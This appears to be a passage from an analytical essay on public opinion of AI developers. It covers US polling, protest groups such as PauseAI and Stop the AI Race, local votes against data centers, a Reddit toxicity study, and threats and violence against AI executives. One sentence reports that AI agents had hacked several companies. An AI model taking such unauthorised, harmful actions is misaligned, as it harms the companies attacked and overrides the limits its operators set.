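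Caltech found that 96 percent of voters had heard of Google, but most of them know it for its search engine and email, so a favorability rating for the company would be weak evidence of how they view it as an AI developer. None of the four executives whose ratings Navigator highlights is from Google.

Questions about developers also have much shorter histories than questions about AI. One of the few that Pew has repeated is how much confidence people have in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In both August 2024 and February 2026, 59 percent had little or none. Gallup has a longer series on trust in businesses to use AI responsibly. *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025) reports that this trust rose from 21 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025. It slipped to 27 percent in 2026. But those businesses include banks and supermarkets, so the series is a poor measure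 of hostility toward the companies that build AI.

### Differences between people

If believing that advanced AI is near makes people hostile, those who expect it soon should dislike developers more than other people of the same age, party and income do. These polls break down their published results by age, party and AI use, but not by when people expect advanced AI.

Loosely held timelines would weaken the link in any survey that asked about both dates and developers, and Annenberg's panel helps to estimate by how much. Its members' views of AI's impact in spring correlated at 0.64 with their views in summer. Suppose opinions of developers are equally stable, and that, as in the earlier example, only 40 percent of the variation in stated dates reflects lasting beliefs. Then

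observed correlation = true correlation × √(0.64 × 0.40)

so the survey would show about half of the true correlation. A true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which a survey of 1,000 people could still detect easily. A weak correlation would therefore be compatible with the hypothesis, but one very close to zero would count against it.

AI use is a rough proxy for expectations about AI's progress, since heavy users have the best view of what it can do, and these users are much less negative about it. In Annenberg's summer wave, 29 percent of people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month expected it to affect the country negatively, compared with 40 percent of light users and 54 percent of those who hadn't used it. Some of this gap exists because people who like AI use it more, but using ChatGPT also improved people's opinion of AI in the British experiment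 by Haslberger and colleagues.

Heavy users are almost as likely as non-users to have the more specific complaints. In the same wave, 57 percent of heavy users and 58 percent of non-users thought AI would be bad for jobs, and 60 and 64 percent, respectively, opposed local data centers. Heavy users still see the harms, but they probably see more benefits than non-users do.

Evidence is mixed on whether heavy AI users are more likely to fear for their own jobs. Gallup reports that workers who use AI frequently are twice as likely as others to fear that it will displace them. In Annenberg's spring wave, about 42 percent of employed heavy users worried about losing work to AI, compared with about 46 percent of employed non-users. The surveys may have counted different kinds of use. Using AI at work, unlike asking a chatbot for recipes, can show people how much of their job it already does.

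Young adults use AI more than older adults, yet by most measures they are the most negative about it. They have also heard more about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 89 percent of adults under 30 had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 69 percent of those 65 and over. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 with no trust at all in businesses' use of AI rose from 29 to 41 percent in the year to May 2026. Young adults have the most years of work ahead of them, so advanced AI would arrive during their careers even if it were a long way off.

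Comparing Democrats with Republicans shows most clearly that people can agree about AI's progress and disagree about its makers. In a YouGov (2026) poll from around the start of June, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In the October ABC poll, 63 percent of Democrats but only 47 percent of Republicans said AI was bad for society. Axios reports that OpenAI's reputation score was just 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and is now 12 points higher. Over those two years, the White House changed hands and several technology executives grew close to the new president. These events explain a gap between the parties much better than a change in beliefs about AI timelines, which would have had to happen in only one party.

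Pew has found that AI experts, the group that has thought most about when advanced AI will arrive, are more favorable toward AI than the public. The Forecasting Research Institute found the same, and its experts also expected faster progress than the public did. These findings suggest that expecting advanced AI soon is not enough on its own to make people hostile.

But people who think AI is dangerous are less likely to make a career of it, and people who work in AI have salaries and friends in the industry. So we can't infer from their optimism how a truck driver would feel if he came to share their timelines. Still, their optimism shows that *b*, the extra hostility for each unit of nearness, can't be large and positive for everyone.

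### Why the timing proves little

Public opinion of AI has worsened since 2021 as the technology has become far more capable, but this is weak evidence for the nearness hypothesis. Pew has six readings over five years, and almost anything that grew during those years would match them about as well as AI progress does, including electricity prices, the amount of AI-written text online and the wealth of technology executives.

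Expectations about jobs are a strong rival cause. Pew found that the share of Americans who think AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026. The age groups that changed their minds most about jobs also became more concerned about AI:

| Age | Change in share expecting fewer jobs, 2024–2026 | Change in share more concerned than excited, 2024–2026 |
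|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +12 points | +16 points |
| 30–49 | +8 points | +4 points |
| 65 and over | +5 points | 0 |
| 50–64 | +3 points | −9 points |

The order is the same in both columns, which would happen by chance one time in 24, so the match isn't strong evidence. Expecting fewer jobs also doesn't necessarily mean expecting much more capable AI soon. A person may expect fewer jobs because she thinks AI will soon match people at most work, or because she thinks today's AI is already good enough for her employer to stop hiring.

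Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate around the clock. He is worried about a capability he expects to arrive, which is close to what the nearness hypothesis describes, but in the quotation he doesn't mention the companies that would build it. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher they also interviewed, directed at least part of her frustration at the president, complaining that he lets AI companies do whatever they want.

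### Outside the United States

Jungco (2025), in *Americans Lead the World in AI Anxiety, Pew Study Shows*, reports that the United States stood out for its skepticism about AI among 25 countries that Pew surveyed, with about half of its adults more concerned than excited. People in many of those countries can use the same chatbots, so differences in what AI can do are unlikely to explain the gap. Americans might think advanced AI is nearer because they hear more predictions that it is coming, and this could make them more worried. National politics, the protection unemployment benefits provide, or general trust in large companies could also explain the gap.

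AI companies are unpopular in Britain too, but YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular. Similarly, when Navigator asked Americans in April which industries had too much influence over politics, more named oil and gas companies (40 percent) than technology and AI companies (34 percent). An industry can evidently become widely disliked for what it sells and how it behaves, even if nobody expects its products to match human intelligence.

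## Organized opposition, with and without the belief that advanced AI is near

Published polls don't show whether the people who dislike AI companies expect advanced AI soon. Protest groups are easier to sort because they state their reasons publicly. One test is whether a group would still have a case if advanced AI were fifty years away. A demand that companies stop training more powerful models would be much less urgent, while residents fighting a data center would object just as strongly, because their electricity bills don't depend on when superintelligence arrives.

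### Groups that think time is short

PauseAI, an international group that began in 2023, wants a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful AI. Joseph Miller, who directs the British branch, writes in *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026) that the goal is for an international agency to decide when developers can safely build stronger systems. Under this plan, any large enough group of countries could veto the release of a superhuman system. The branch deliberately campaigns on human-level and superhuman AI rather than on the harm AI does today.

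A sense that time is running out has been part of the message from the beginning. *TOMORROW*, a post announcing PauseAI's international protest of October 2023, told legislators to hurry because "we may not have that long". *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) is by someone who joined a London march in February 2026 and wouldn't be shocked if AI labs built superintelligence within five years, but would be surprised if it took them fifty. The writer thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, but is otherwise optimistic about AI and calls the concern about its water use dumb. This is a very clear case of the nearness hypothesis, since the writer probably wouldn't have joined the march without the belief about superintelligence.

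Stop AI, a group in the San Francisco Bay Area, goes further than PauseAI. When it announced a protest in July 2025, it demanded that the US government shut down OpenAI, close every other company building artificial general intelligence, and ban the technology permanently. In September 2025, activists went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's in London. A hunger strike makes more sense to someone who expects advanced AI soon than to someone who expects it decades from now.

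Michaël Trazzi, one of the London hunger strikers, later organized marches under the name Stop the AI Race. The group's only demand is the conditional pause that attracted Robin Sloan, in which each company promises to stop if all the others do. According to Stop the AI Race, this was also the main demand of the protest at Google DeepMind, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in January 2026 that he was open to the idea. PauseAI counts his support as its first win but has yet to persuade the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

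This win is small so far, because a conditional promise to pause requires nothing of a developer until every rival has made it too. Trazzi's plan depends on all of them making it, and he thinks a pause can be enforced once they have (Campbell 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*). The hard part is checking that nobody cheats. According to an Anthropic Institute post that Sloan quotes, the company would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so, but the systems for verifying this don't exist yet.

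The belief that advanced AI is near can lead people to protest without making them hate developers. These groups are surprisingly friendly toward the people they want to stop. Joseph Miller describes PauseAI UK's tone as measured and its commitment to nonviolence as absolute. Sloan found the July march in San Francisco "goofy and polite", with a marching band. In *Michael Trazzi's Quick takes*, Trazzi invited employees of AI companies to join a September march.

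Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then resigned from Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the two companies were "gambling with our lives".

### Turnout and the pace of AI progress

PauseAI UK's plan for growth relies on a version of the nearness hypothesis. Joseph Miller imagines that people need different amounts of evidence before they worry about superhuman AI, and that these amounts follow a bell curve. In his model, as AI improves, more people have enough evidence to worry. He therefore expects AI progress to be the main cause of the group's growth, and calls it the group's most effective marketing tool.

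The bell curve implies that the number of worried people should grow more slowly in percentage terms as AI improves. Suppose AI has passed the thresholds of everyone more than three standard deviations below the average, which is about 0.13 percent of people. If AI improves by one standard deviation, the worried share rises to 2.3 percent, 17 times as many people. The next two steps of the same size raise it to 16 percent (7 times as many) and then 50 percent (3 times as many). Early exponential growth is therefore weak evidence of how large a movement will become.

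The model also assumes that people notice AI improving, but many don't. Concern about AI in Pew's surveys has been flat since 2023, though Pew asks about AI in daily life rather than superhuman AI.

Joseph Miller says turnout at PauseAI UK's protests has doubled "(very) roughly" every seven months. The largest was the London march of February 28, 2026, which PauseAI organized with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with AI's present harms. About 300 people came, but Miller says the two groups were equally represented, so only about 150 count toward PauseAI's turnout. A commenter on his post disagreed with his growth estimate, putting attendance at four protests over two and a half years at about 20, 20, 40 and 150. On those figures, turnout doubled every ten months on average, but it didn't grow between the first two protests, and most of the growth came at the last one.

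Even the count for a single march can be far off. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives an estimate of 300 people at the peak of the February march, and Pull the Plug's figure of 500 over the whole day. A volunteer who marched wrote in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) that thousands took part. One inflated count could make the series appear to double three extra times.

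In September 2026, interest in PauseAI grew much faster than AI capabilities did. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reports that tens of thousands of people signed up within days. AI agents had recently hacked several companies. Then, on September 8, Coxon published his accusation, and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Joseph Miller told Foot, "Suddenly the message clicks." He had been making much the same argument since 2023, when two people came to PauseAI UK's first protest.

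This surge is probably the best evidence that perceived nearness can mobilize people, but it doesn't separate the effect of nearness from other causes. Readers learned that AI was dangerous, that it might become catastrophic soon, and that people inside the companies thought so too. Learning what insiders thought could make someone angrier at developers even if her timeline stayed the same, because it suggests that developers know what they are risking. The reported time frames also varied. Foot's article mentions a 10 percent chance of extinction "by the end of the decade", about four years away, while Hubinger's statement covered ten years.

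Signing up is also much easier than marching. The largest counted AI protest of the autumn, a PauseAI rally on November 21, drew around 1,000 people. Even if "tens of thousands" meant only 20,000 and everyone at the rally was a new recruit, only one recruit in twenty would have come. About the same proportion of Dutch opponents of cruise missiles joined the protest that Klandermans and Oegema studied.

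The table below shows turnout at protests in 2026. The London figure for February comes from Transformer. The San Francisco figures come, in order, from Campbell, Sloan, Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, and KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). The last two rows come from Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026).

| Date | Protest | Turnout |
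|---|---|---|
| Saturday, February 28 | PauseAI and Pull the Plug, London | About 300 at the peak |
| Saturday, March 21 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | Dozens |
| Saturday, July 11 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | Low hundreds |
| Thursday, September 17 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | About two dozen |
| Tuesday, October 20 | National walkout, at OpenAI in San Francisco | About two dozen |
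| Saturday, November 21 | PauseAI rally | About 1,000 |
| Saturday, December 5 | Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, London | Hundreds |

The San Francisco protest of September 17 was one of the smallest, although it came nine days after Hubinger's and Coxon's statements. If turnout rose with the belief that advanced AI is near, it should have been one of the biggest. The obvious explanation for the low turnout is that the protest was on a Thursday morning. The two smallest protests were both on weekdays, when most people have to work, so the day of the week seems to affect turnout more than recent news about AI does.

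Organizers have usually timed protests to political events. PauseAI's protests of October 21, 2023 came shortly before the first international AI safety summit, and *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) announced another for November 1 at Bletchley Park, where the summit took place. PauseAI's *Next International Protest* called for protests in several countries around the Paris AI summit of February 2025. These events were scheduled well in advance, so the timing of the protests doesn't show whether something had just alarmed the public.

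Convenience also affects protest turnout. Joseph Miller says people sign up more readily for a conference than for a protest, so PauseAI UK holds the two close together and invites the conference audience to the protest as well.

In September 2026, organizers did react to the news. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports a protest at Downing Street after Hubinger's warning. Trazzi called a "rapid-response" march, probably the one on September 17, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said government should help control the pace of AI. None of the protests described here was a response to a new model's release. Among the events organizers did respond to, the warnings from inside the companies come closest to public statements that advanced AI is near.

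### Data centers, artists and jobs

The largest organized opposition to AI doesn't depend on beliefs about superintelligence. On November 3, 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures that would restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained of utility bills, water use and air pollution.

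*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) reports that governments have also temporarily halted data center construction in San Francisco, the Canadian city of Hamilton, New York State and Thailand. PauseAI has campaigned for a pause in advanced AI development since 2023 but has not achieved anything comparable.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 cases in which people made specific demands of those who build, use or regulate AI, helps to explain the difference. Outcomes depended on how tangible the harm was, whether people could attribute it to someone, how visible the coalition was, how much the institution would lose by giving in, and whether anyone could enforce a decision. Campaigns against data centers do well on all of these. Residents can identify the site and its owner and show their bills to a council,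 which can refuse a permit. Campaigns for a worldwide pause to prevent extinction are harder to win because nobody can document a harm that hasn't happened and no single government can order the pause.

But Pi and colleagues found that success is often partial or reversible. A company that loses a vote in one town can build in another.

These votes are also an uncertain measure of hostility toward AI developers, because they show what people wanted to stop but not why. A resident may not know which company will rent the building, and a voter who fears superintelligence might vote against a data center because it is the only AI question on her ballot.

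Artists have a more personal grievance, because they think AI companies have already taken something from them. At the February march in London, Transformer met an illustrator who had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". She complained that AI was scraping artists' work and replacing them. Her objection to the scraping would stand even if AI never improved again. *From #AISlop to Parliament* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that by June, artists and activists were also organizing over copyright, jobs and creative control.

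Opposition over jobs is harder to classify, because some people have already lost work and others only expect to. Pi and colleagues found that unions and professional associations often act before any harm has occurred, to protect standards in their field.

Job losses may yet produce larger protests than fear of extinction does. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, a forum post from July 2025, gave about a 33 percent chance that a flashpoint within two years would lead millions of people worldwide to protest against increasingly powerful AI, with large-scale replacement of workers the most likely cause. Seventeen months later, no protests of that size have happened. Joseph Miller also thinks automation or autonomous weapons will move many people more than extinction will, and he sees these worries as a step toward concern about extinction.

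### Abuse on Reddit

Few people march against AI, but many argue about it online. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of that argument, draws on 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026. Fifteen of the communities oppose AI, four support it, two host debates, and four are large general AI forums.

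Zhang and colleagues had about 336,000 posts after removing deleted and very short ones. They used a language model to identify the toxic posts and the main target of each. A post was toxic if it was rude or disrespectful enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion, so strong criticism of a company didn't count unless it became insulting. When checked against 766 posts that people had labeled, the model found 79 percent of the toxic posts, and 73 percent of the posts it flagged were toxic, so the toxicity rates are approximate.

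In the 21 communities devoted to the conflict over AI, 30 percent of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4 percent in the general forums. The rate was 36 percent in communities that support AI and 29 percent in those that oppose it, but rates varied so much between communities that this difference could be due to chance.

Much of the abuse targeted people on the other side of the AI debate rather than developers. In communities that oppose AI, 46.5 percent of toxic posts attacked people who use or defend it, and in communities that support AI, 67 percent attacked its opponents. The general forums were the only ones where most toxic posts (67.5 percent) attacked AI systems and companies. Zhang and colleagues combine systems and companies in that figure, so it includes insults aimed at chatbots. Only about 3 percent of all posts in the general forums were attacks of this kind.

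The toxicity rate rose from 24 percent in 2023 to 30 percent in 2024. After that it stayed between 27 and 35 percent every month, while AI improved enormously. The number of posts grew much faster, from 124 in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026. At those rates, the number of toxic posts went from roughly 30 a month to roughly 1,400. So hostility can grow because more people join an argument, even if the argument becomes no nastier. (Some of the growth reflects new communities rather than new opponents. The largest one opposed to AI had its first post in March 2025.)

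That month, OpenAI also released a much better image generator, a rare chance to observe the reaction to a single capability demonstration. People used it to imitate the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Posts in the conflict communities rose by 141 percent, while the toxicity rate hardly changed. The controversy was mostly about art and consent, so the event probably increased hostility through *c*, the routes that don't involve perceived nearness.

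The communities' names also suggest that most of them didn't form around fear of extinction. Several names refer to AI art or low-quality AI content, and only one refers to AI's dangers. The community with that name supplied 3.5 percent of the posts that the researchers analyzed from communities opposed to AI. A community's name is only a rough guide to what people discuss there, however.

Zhang and colleagues also identified 3,312 posts about actions against AI, such as boycotts, legal complaints, detecting AI-written text and protecting artwork from use in training. In the raw figures, 27 percent of people who posted about such actions also posted something toxic, compared with 11 percent of all users. But they also post much more, which gives them more chances to post something toxic, and they gather in more heated communities.

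The researchers adjusted for this using odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in two groups. Before adjustment, the odds of posting abuse were 3 times as high for people who posted about actions as for those who didn't. Adjusting for the number of posts reduced the ratio to 1.41, and also adjusting for each person's main community reduced it to 0.69. If 20 percent of comparable users in a community posted abuse, a ratio of 0.69 would mean that about 15 percent of those who posted about actions did.

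This fits the evidence from McCauley and Moskalenko that radical opinion and action are separate, but the support is modest because a post counted as being about an action even if it only discussed one or asked how to do it. Many posts in the general forums were about cheating at school. The people in the study may be calmer because they were exchanging practical advice, and nobody knows how many of them took any action.

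### Whether companies stoke the fear

Some critics think that groups like PauseAI are spreading AI companies' advertising. Luccioni and LaCroix describe public fear of AI as a *moral panic*, a sociologist's term for an outcry out of proportion to the harm, in which the public blames a convenient villain for deeper social problems. Authorities usually stir up moral panics against outsiders, but Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the people raising the alarm about AI are the chief executives, scientists and investors behind it. Warning that a technology could destroy civilization makes it look immensely powerful to investors. It also draws attention away from what companies are doing now and gives those companies more influence over how governments regulate AI.

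On this view, protesters make things worse when they talk about "AI" as a single, increasingly independent force, because they confirm the companies' description of it and shift blame away from the people who make the decisions. The placards that Luccioni and LaCroix describe do show how vague the target can be. They feature killer robots, surveillance cameras and the water that chatbots use, which are problems with different causes and different people to blame.

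The companies plainly have an interest in seeming powerful, but that can't explain everyone who warns about AI. Stuart Russell, a University of California academic who wrote a standard AI textbook, compares building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette with everyone on the planet in PauseAI (2026). Coxon quit his job at Anthropic and then accused the company of acting irresponsibly. Joseph Miller told Foot that he understood why people might suspect "some bizarre marketing stunt", but that many of the world's top scientists agree about the risk.

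The argument that warnings about AI are promotion is hard to test on people who still work at the companies, because it treats calling AI safe and calling it deadly as equally promotional. A better test is whether the warnings hurt the company's business. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers must slow the pace at which they improve AI. That is an odd thing to tell investors who are paying for fast improvement, though less odd if he expected regulation to hurt smaller rivals more. His statement therefore doesn't settle whether the warnings are promotion, but a slowdown that hurt the company's business would.

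Luccioni and LaCroix's claim about distraction has better evidence against it. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction did not consistently make people less worried about AI's immediate harms.

Whether the warnings are sincere doesn't matter much for the nearness hypothesis, because an exaggerated claim can still change when people expect advanced AI and make them hostile. The warnings have led tens of thousands of people to join a campaign against the companies' next product, even if the companies meant them as marketing. The companies may also be speaking to two audiences. Meta's chief executive said in November that "superintelligence is arriving," which is good news to a shareholder. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reports the same remark alongside politicians' demands to stop.

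### Marching together

The two kinds of opposition have increasingly protested together. In February, PauseAI marched with Pull the Plug, which was founded by a former story editor in the film industry and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. At the march, PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction, while an academic who had won a legal case against Apple spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Many marchers told Transformer they were worried about data centers and water. One marcher with a degree in computational intelligence doubted that AI was close to having catastrophic abilities but was alarmed by how quickly it was improving.

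The American walkout of October 20 went further in combining them. Its organizer, Irreplaceable, began in August, and KQED lists climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions among its founders. Partners included Stop the AI Race as well as National Nurses United and Food & Water Watch. Activists rallied across 50 cities and college campuses. One sign outside OpenAI's office read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

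Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* shows how a belief about AI's future can strengthen a complaint about the present. It quotes Hubinger, Coxon and other insiders on the danger of extinction, and accuses AI companies of already stealing people's work and destroying their jobs. Someone angry about her electricity bill can become angrier at a company whose own staff think it might kill her, even if she doesn't share Hubinger's view of the future.

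The alliance is sometimes looser. When Pull the Plug marched again on December 5, it did so with Extinction Rebellion, two weeks after PauseAI's separate rally. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* listed misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage as reasons to come but did not mention superintelligence. According to Mills, giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were at the front of the march. Of the London marches described here, this one relied least on the belief that advanced AI is near and most openly mocked the people building it.

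## Threats and violence against AI companies and their staff

Nearly everyone who protests against AI does so peacefully. The most serious known attack on an AI developer took place at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on April 10, 2026. The suspect had warned that AI would cause human extinction, but his lawyer says he was psychotic at the time of the attack, so the case may be weaker evidence for the nearness hypothesis than it appears. The motives in most other incidents are different or unknown.

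### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Before dawn, a firebomb set fire to a gate outside the home of OpenAI's CEO. Less than an hour later, a man hit the glass doors of the company's headquarters with a chair and, according to security staff, said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Nobody was hurt, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

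California prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, which carry sentences of 19 years to life. He also faces federal charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives, punishable by up to 20 years, and possessing an unregistered firearm, punishable by up to 10, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). Federal law counts a firebomb as a firearm. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder.

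In the department's announcement, the US attorney promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had meant to change public policy or coerce officials. Some news stories said that federal officials were already doing so.

The evidence about the suspect's motive comes mainly from writings that investigators attribute to him. Police say he was carrying a document titled "Your Last Warning". According to the federal complaint, he wrote there about "our impending extinction", called for killing AI executives and investors, and admitted trying to kill Altman. No court has ruled on these allegations. If the document is genuine, he blamed AI developers for putting everyone's life in danger.

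He had apparently held this view for some time. Before the attack, he told the makers of a podcast that AI would probably end the human race, according to *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026). KRDO reports that he also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts, a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors have charged with killing the insurer UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in December 2024. He called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" online, after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and his tone hardened over time, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’*.

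Four months before the attack, he posted "We are close to midnight, it’s time to actually act" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), which is the best evidence that he was influenced by a belief that superhuman AI was near. This sounds like the deadline that de Garis expected to drive people to attack the heads of AI companies. But by "midnight" he could have meant that superhuman AI was a year away, or that it was ten years away and the last chance to stop it was passing.

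By April 12, The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) had reported that fear of extinction was the likely motive. Two days later, the defendant's lawyers attributed his actions to an acute mental health crisis. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) also reports a statement from his parents, who said that he had been "suffering recently from a mental illness crisis", that they had been trying to get him treatment, and that he had never been arrested before. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best", while the district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the evidence showed that he intended to commit murder.

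At a hearing on July 8, the court heard that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, a program in which defendants receive treatment instead of going to trial. Ward said the defense wasn't pursuing diversion for now. She described his condition at the time of the alleged attack as acute psychosis and said he was receiving treatment. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19, at which prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

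The attacker's illness and his fear of extinction could both have contributed. Most people with psychosis never attack anyone, nor do most people who think AI will kill everyone, so neither explains the attack alone. The timing doesn't separate their effects, because his messages became more urgent in the same months that his parents say he was ill. The illness may have made the danger feel closer, or his belief that the end was close may have worsened his illness.

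If he had never heard that AI might cause extinction, he might have hurt nobody, or he might have become fixated on some other danger and attacked someone else. In the second case, his belief about AI would explain why he targeted Altman but not why he attacked anyone. More talk of extinction would then make AI developers less safe without making the country as a whole more violent.

Moreno-Gama may not have acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that in June police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but if someone did help him, his illness would be a much less complete explanation for the attack.

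### Gunfire two days later

On April 12, two people aged 23 and 25 allegedly fired at Altman's house from a car. Police later caught them, but Fortune (2026) reported it was unclear whether they were targeting Altman. The Spectator places the shots "near" the house and reports that OpenAI considers the incident unrelated to him. The magazine's writer wasn't sure whether to believe this, since OpenAI might not want to announce a second attack in one weekend.

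The motive is unknown, and in these accounts only the location connects the pair to AI. Counting the shooting would double the number of attacks on Altman that week and make an isolated case look like the start of a campaign.

### Other threats and attacks

The next table lists both incidents with others from 2025 and 2026. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) is the source for the arson, and The Wall Street Journal's *The AI backlash has tech executives fearing for their lives* is the source for the incident at Anthropic. The last two rows come from Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026), which summarizes the Journal's July 2026 reporting.

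| Date | Incident | Known motive |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Arson at a construction site by an anarchist cell | Opposition to technology |
| April 6, 2026 | Thirteen shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data center | Opposition to data centers, judging by a note at the scene |
| April 10, 2026 | Firebomb at Altman's home and threats at OpenAI | Fear of extinction, judging by writings attributed to the suspect; his lawyer cites psychosis |
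| April 12, 2026 | Gunfire at or near Altman's home | Unknown |
| April 15, 2026 | Man in Anthropic's lobby says an executive is "going to be killed" | Unknown |
| Late February to May 2026 | Sevenfold rise in threats against AI executives and data centers | No breakdown |
| Months before July 2026 | Threats to staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies | Mostly unknown; some came from people who had applied for jobs there |

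Only the attack on Altman's home is known to be connected to fears of human extinction. None of the incidents is known to be connected to job losses, even though Geoffrey Miller and many others expected unemployment to be the main cause of a backlash. People who lose their jobs to AI may prefer to vote, strike or sue. But there are so few cases, and so many unknown motives, that one arrest could change this pattern.

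The man at Anthropic may not have been hostile. He was carrying an envelope marked with the executive's name, and he told a guard that he needed to warn someone. He might have been making a threat, passing on a real warning or suffering from a delusion. The encounter ended without force or an arrest.

Il Post reports that some of the people who threatened AI staff had applied to work at the companies, but it doesn't say that the companies had rejected them. An applicant who turns abusive after a rejection has a personal grievance and is not evidence that the public fears superintelligence. However, someone who already hated a company could apply to get closer to its staff.

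The figure of a sevenfold rise in three months comes from Liferaft, a company that monitors the web for corporate security departments. It is hard to interpret without knowing whether the number of threats went from 10 to 70 or from 10,000 to 70,000. The period also includes the attack on Altman's home, which probably inspired some of the threats. Liferaft counts threats to data centers together with threats to executives, so the figure combines threats from people angry about their electricity bills with threats from the people most likely to fear superintelligence. Liferaft also sells protection against such threats, which gives it a commercial interest in reporting a large increase. Il Post reports that San Francisco police responded several times to threats against AI staff, which supports the claim that such threats are a real problem, though not the size of the increase.

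Some attackers want to destroy technology in general. GNET (2026), a research network that studies extremism online, describes a belief common among them that all technology forms one "mega-machine" that reduces people to cogs. They see AI as a powerful symbol of that machine. They can be hostile to AI without expecting it to become superhuman soon, or ever, because they think the machine has already enslaved them. Their violence would fall under *c*, the part of hostility that doesn't depend on how near people think superhuman AI is.

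### Who is responsible

About a week after the attack on Altman's home, OpenAI executive Chris Lehane said that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences", according to Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Jenkins had already asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

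Warnings about extinction probably influenced the suspect. He spent time in online communities that discuss the risks of AI, and his alleged manifesto repeats their main fear. But those warnings can't explain why he turned to violence when millions of others who worry about extinction didn't. They also can't explain the shots fired at the Indianapolis councilman's home, if the note left there gave the real motive.

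Contributing to an attack is also different from being to blame for it. Suppose a newspaper reports that a factory is poisoning a river, and a reader sets fire to the owner's house. The article helped cause the fire, but few people would blame the reporter if the story was true and she hadn't encouraged violence. Likewise, whether people who warn of extinction are acting irresponsibly depends mostly on how well founded their warnings are and what they tell their audience to do.

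The leading advocacy groups told people not to use violence. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible". PauseAI also condemned it. The suspect had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators considered one ambiguous and warned him.

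PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) argues that organized, peaceful movements make violence less likely, because frightened people look for something to do and, without a movement, may act alone with nobody urging restraint. The group says the suspect never attended an event or joined a campaign.

This fits the argument but doesn't prove it. He had a peaceful option for two years and didn't take it, so offering one isn't enough. People who took part in PauseAI's campaigns may have been less inclined to violence from the start. The same problem affects the comparison by Bartlett, Birdwell and King, which found that nonviolent radicals were more likely than terrorists to have joined political protests.

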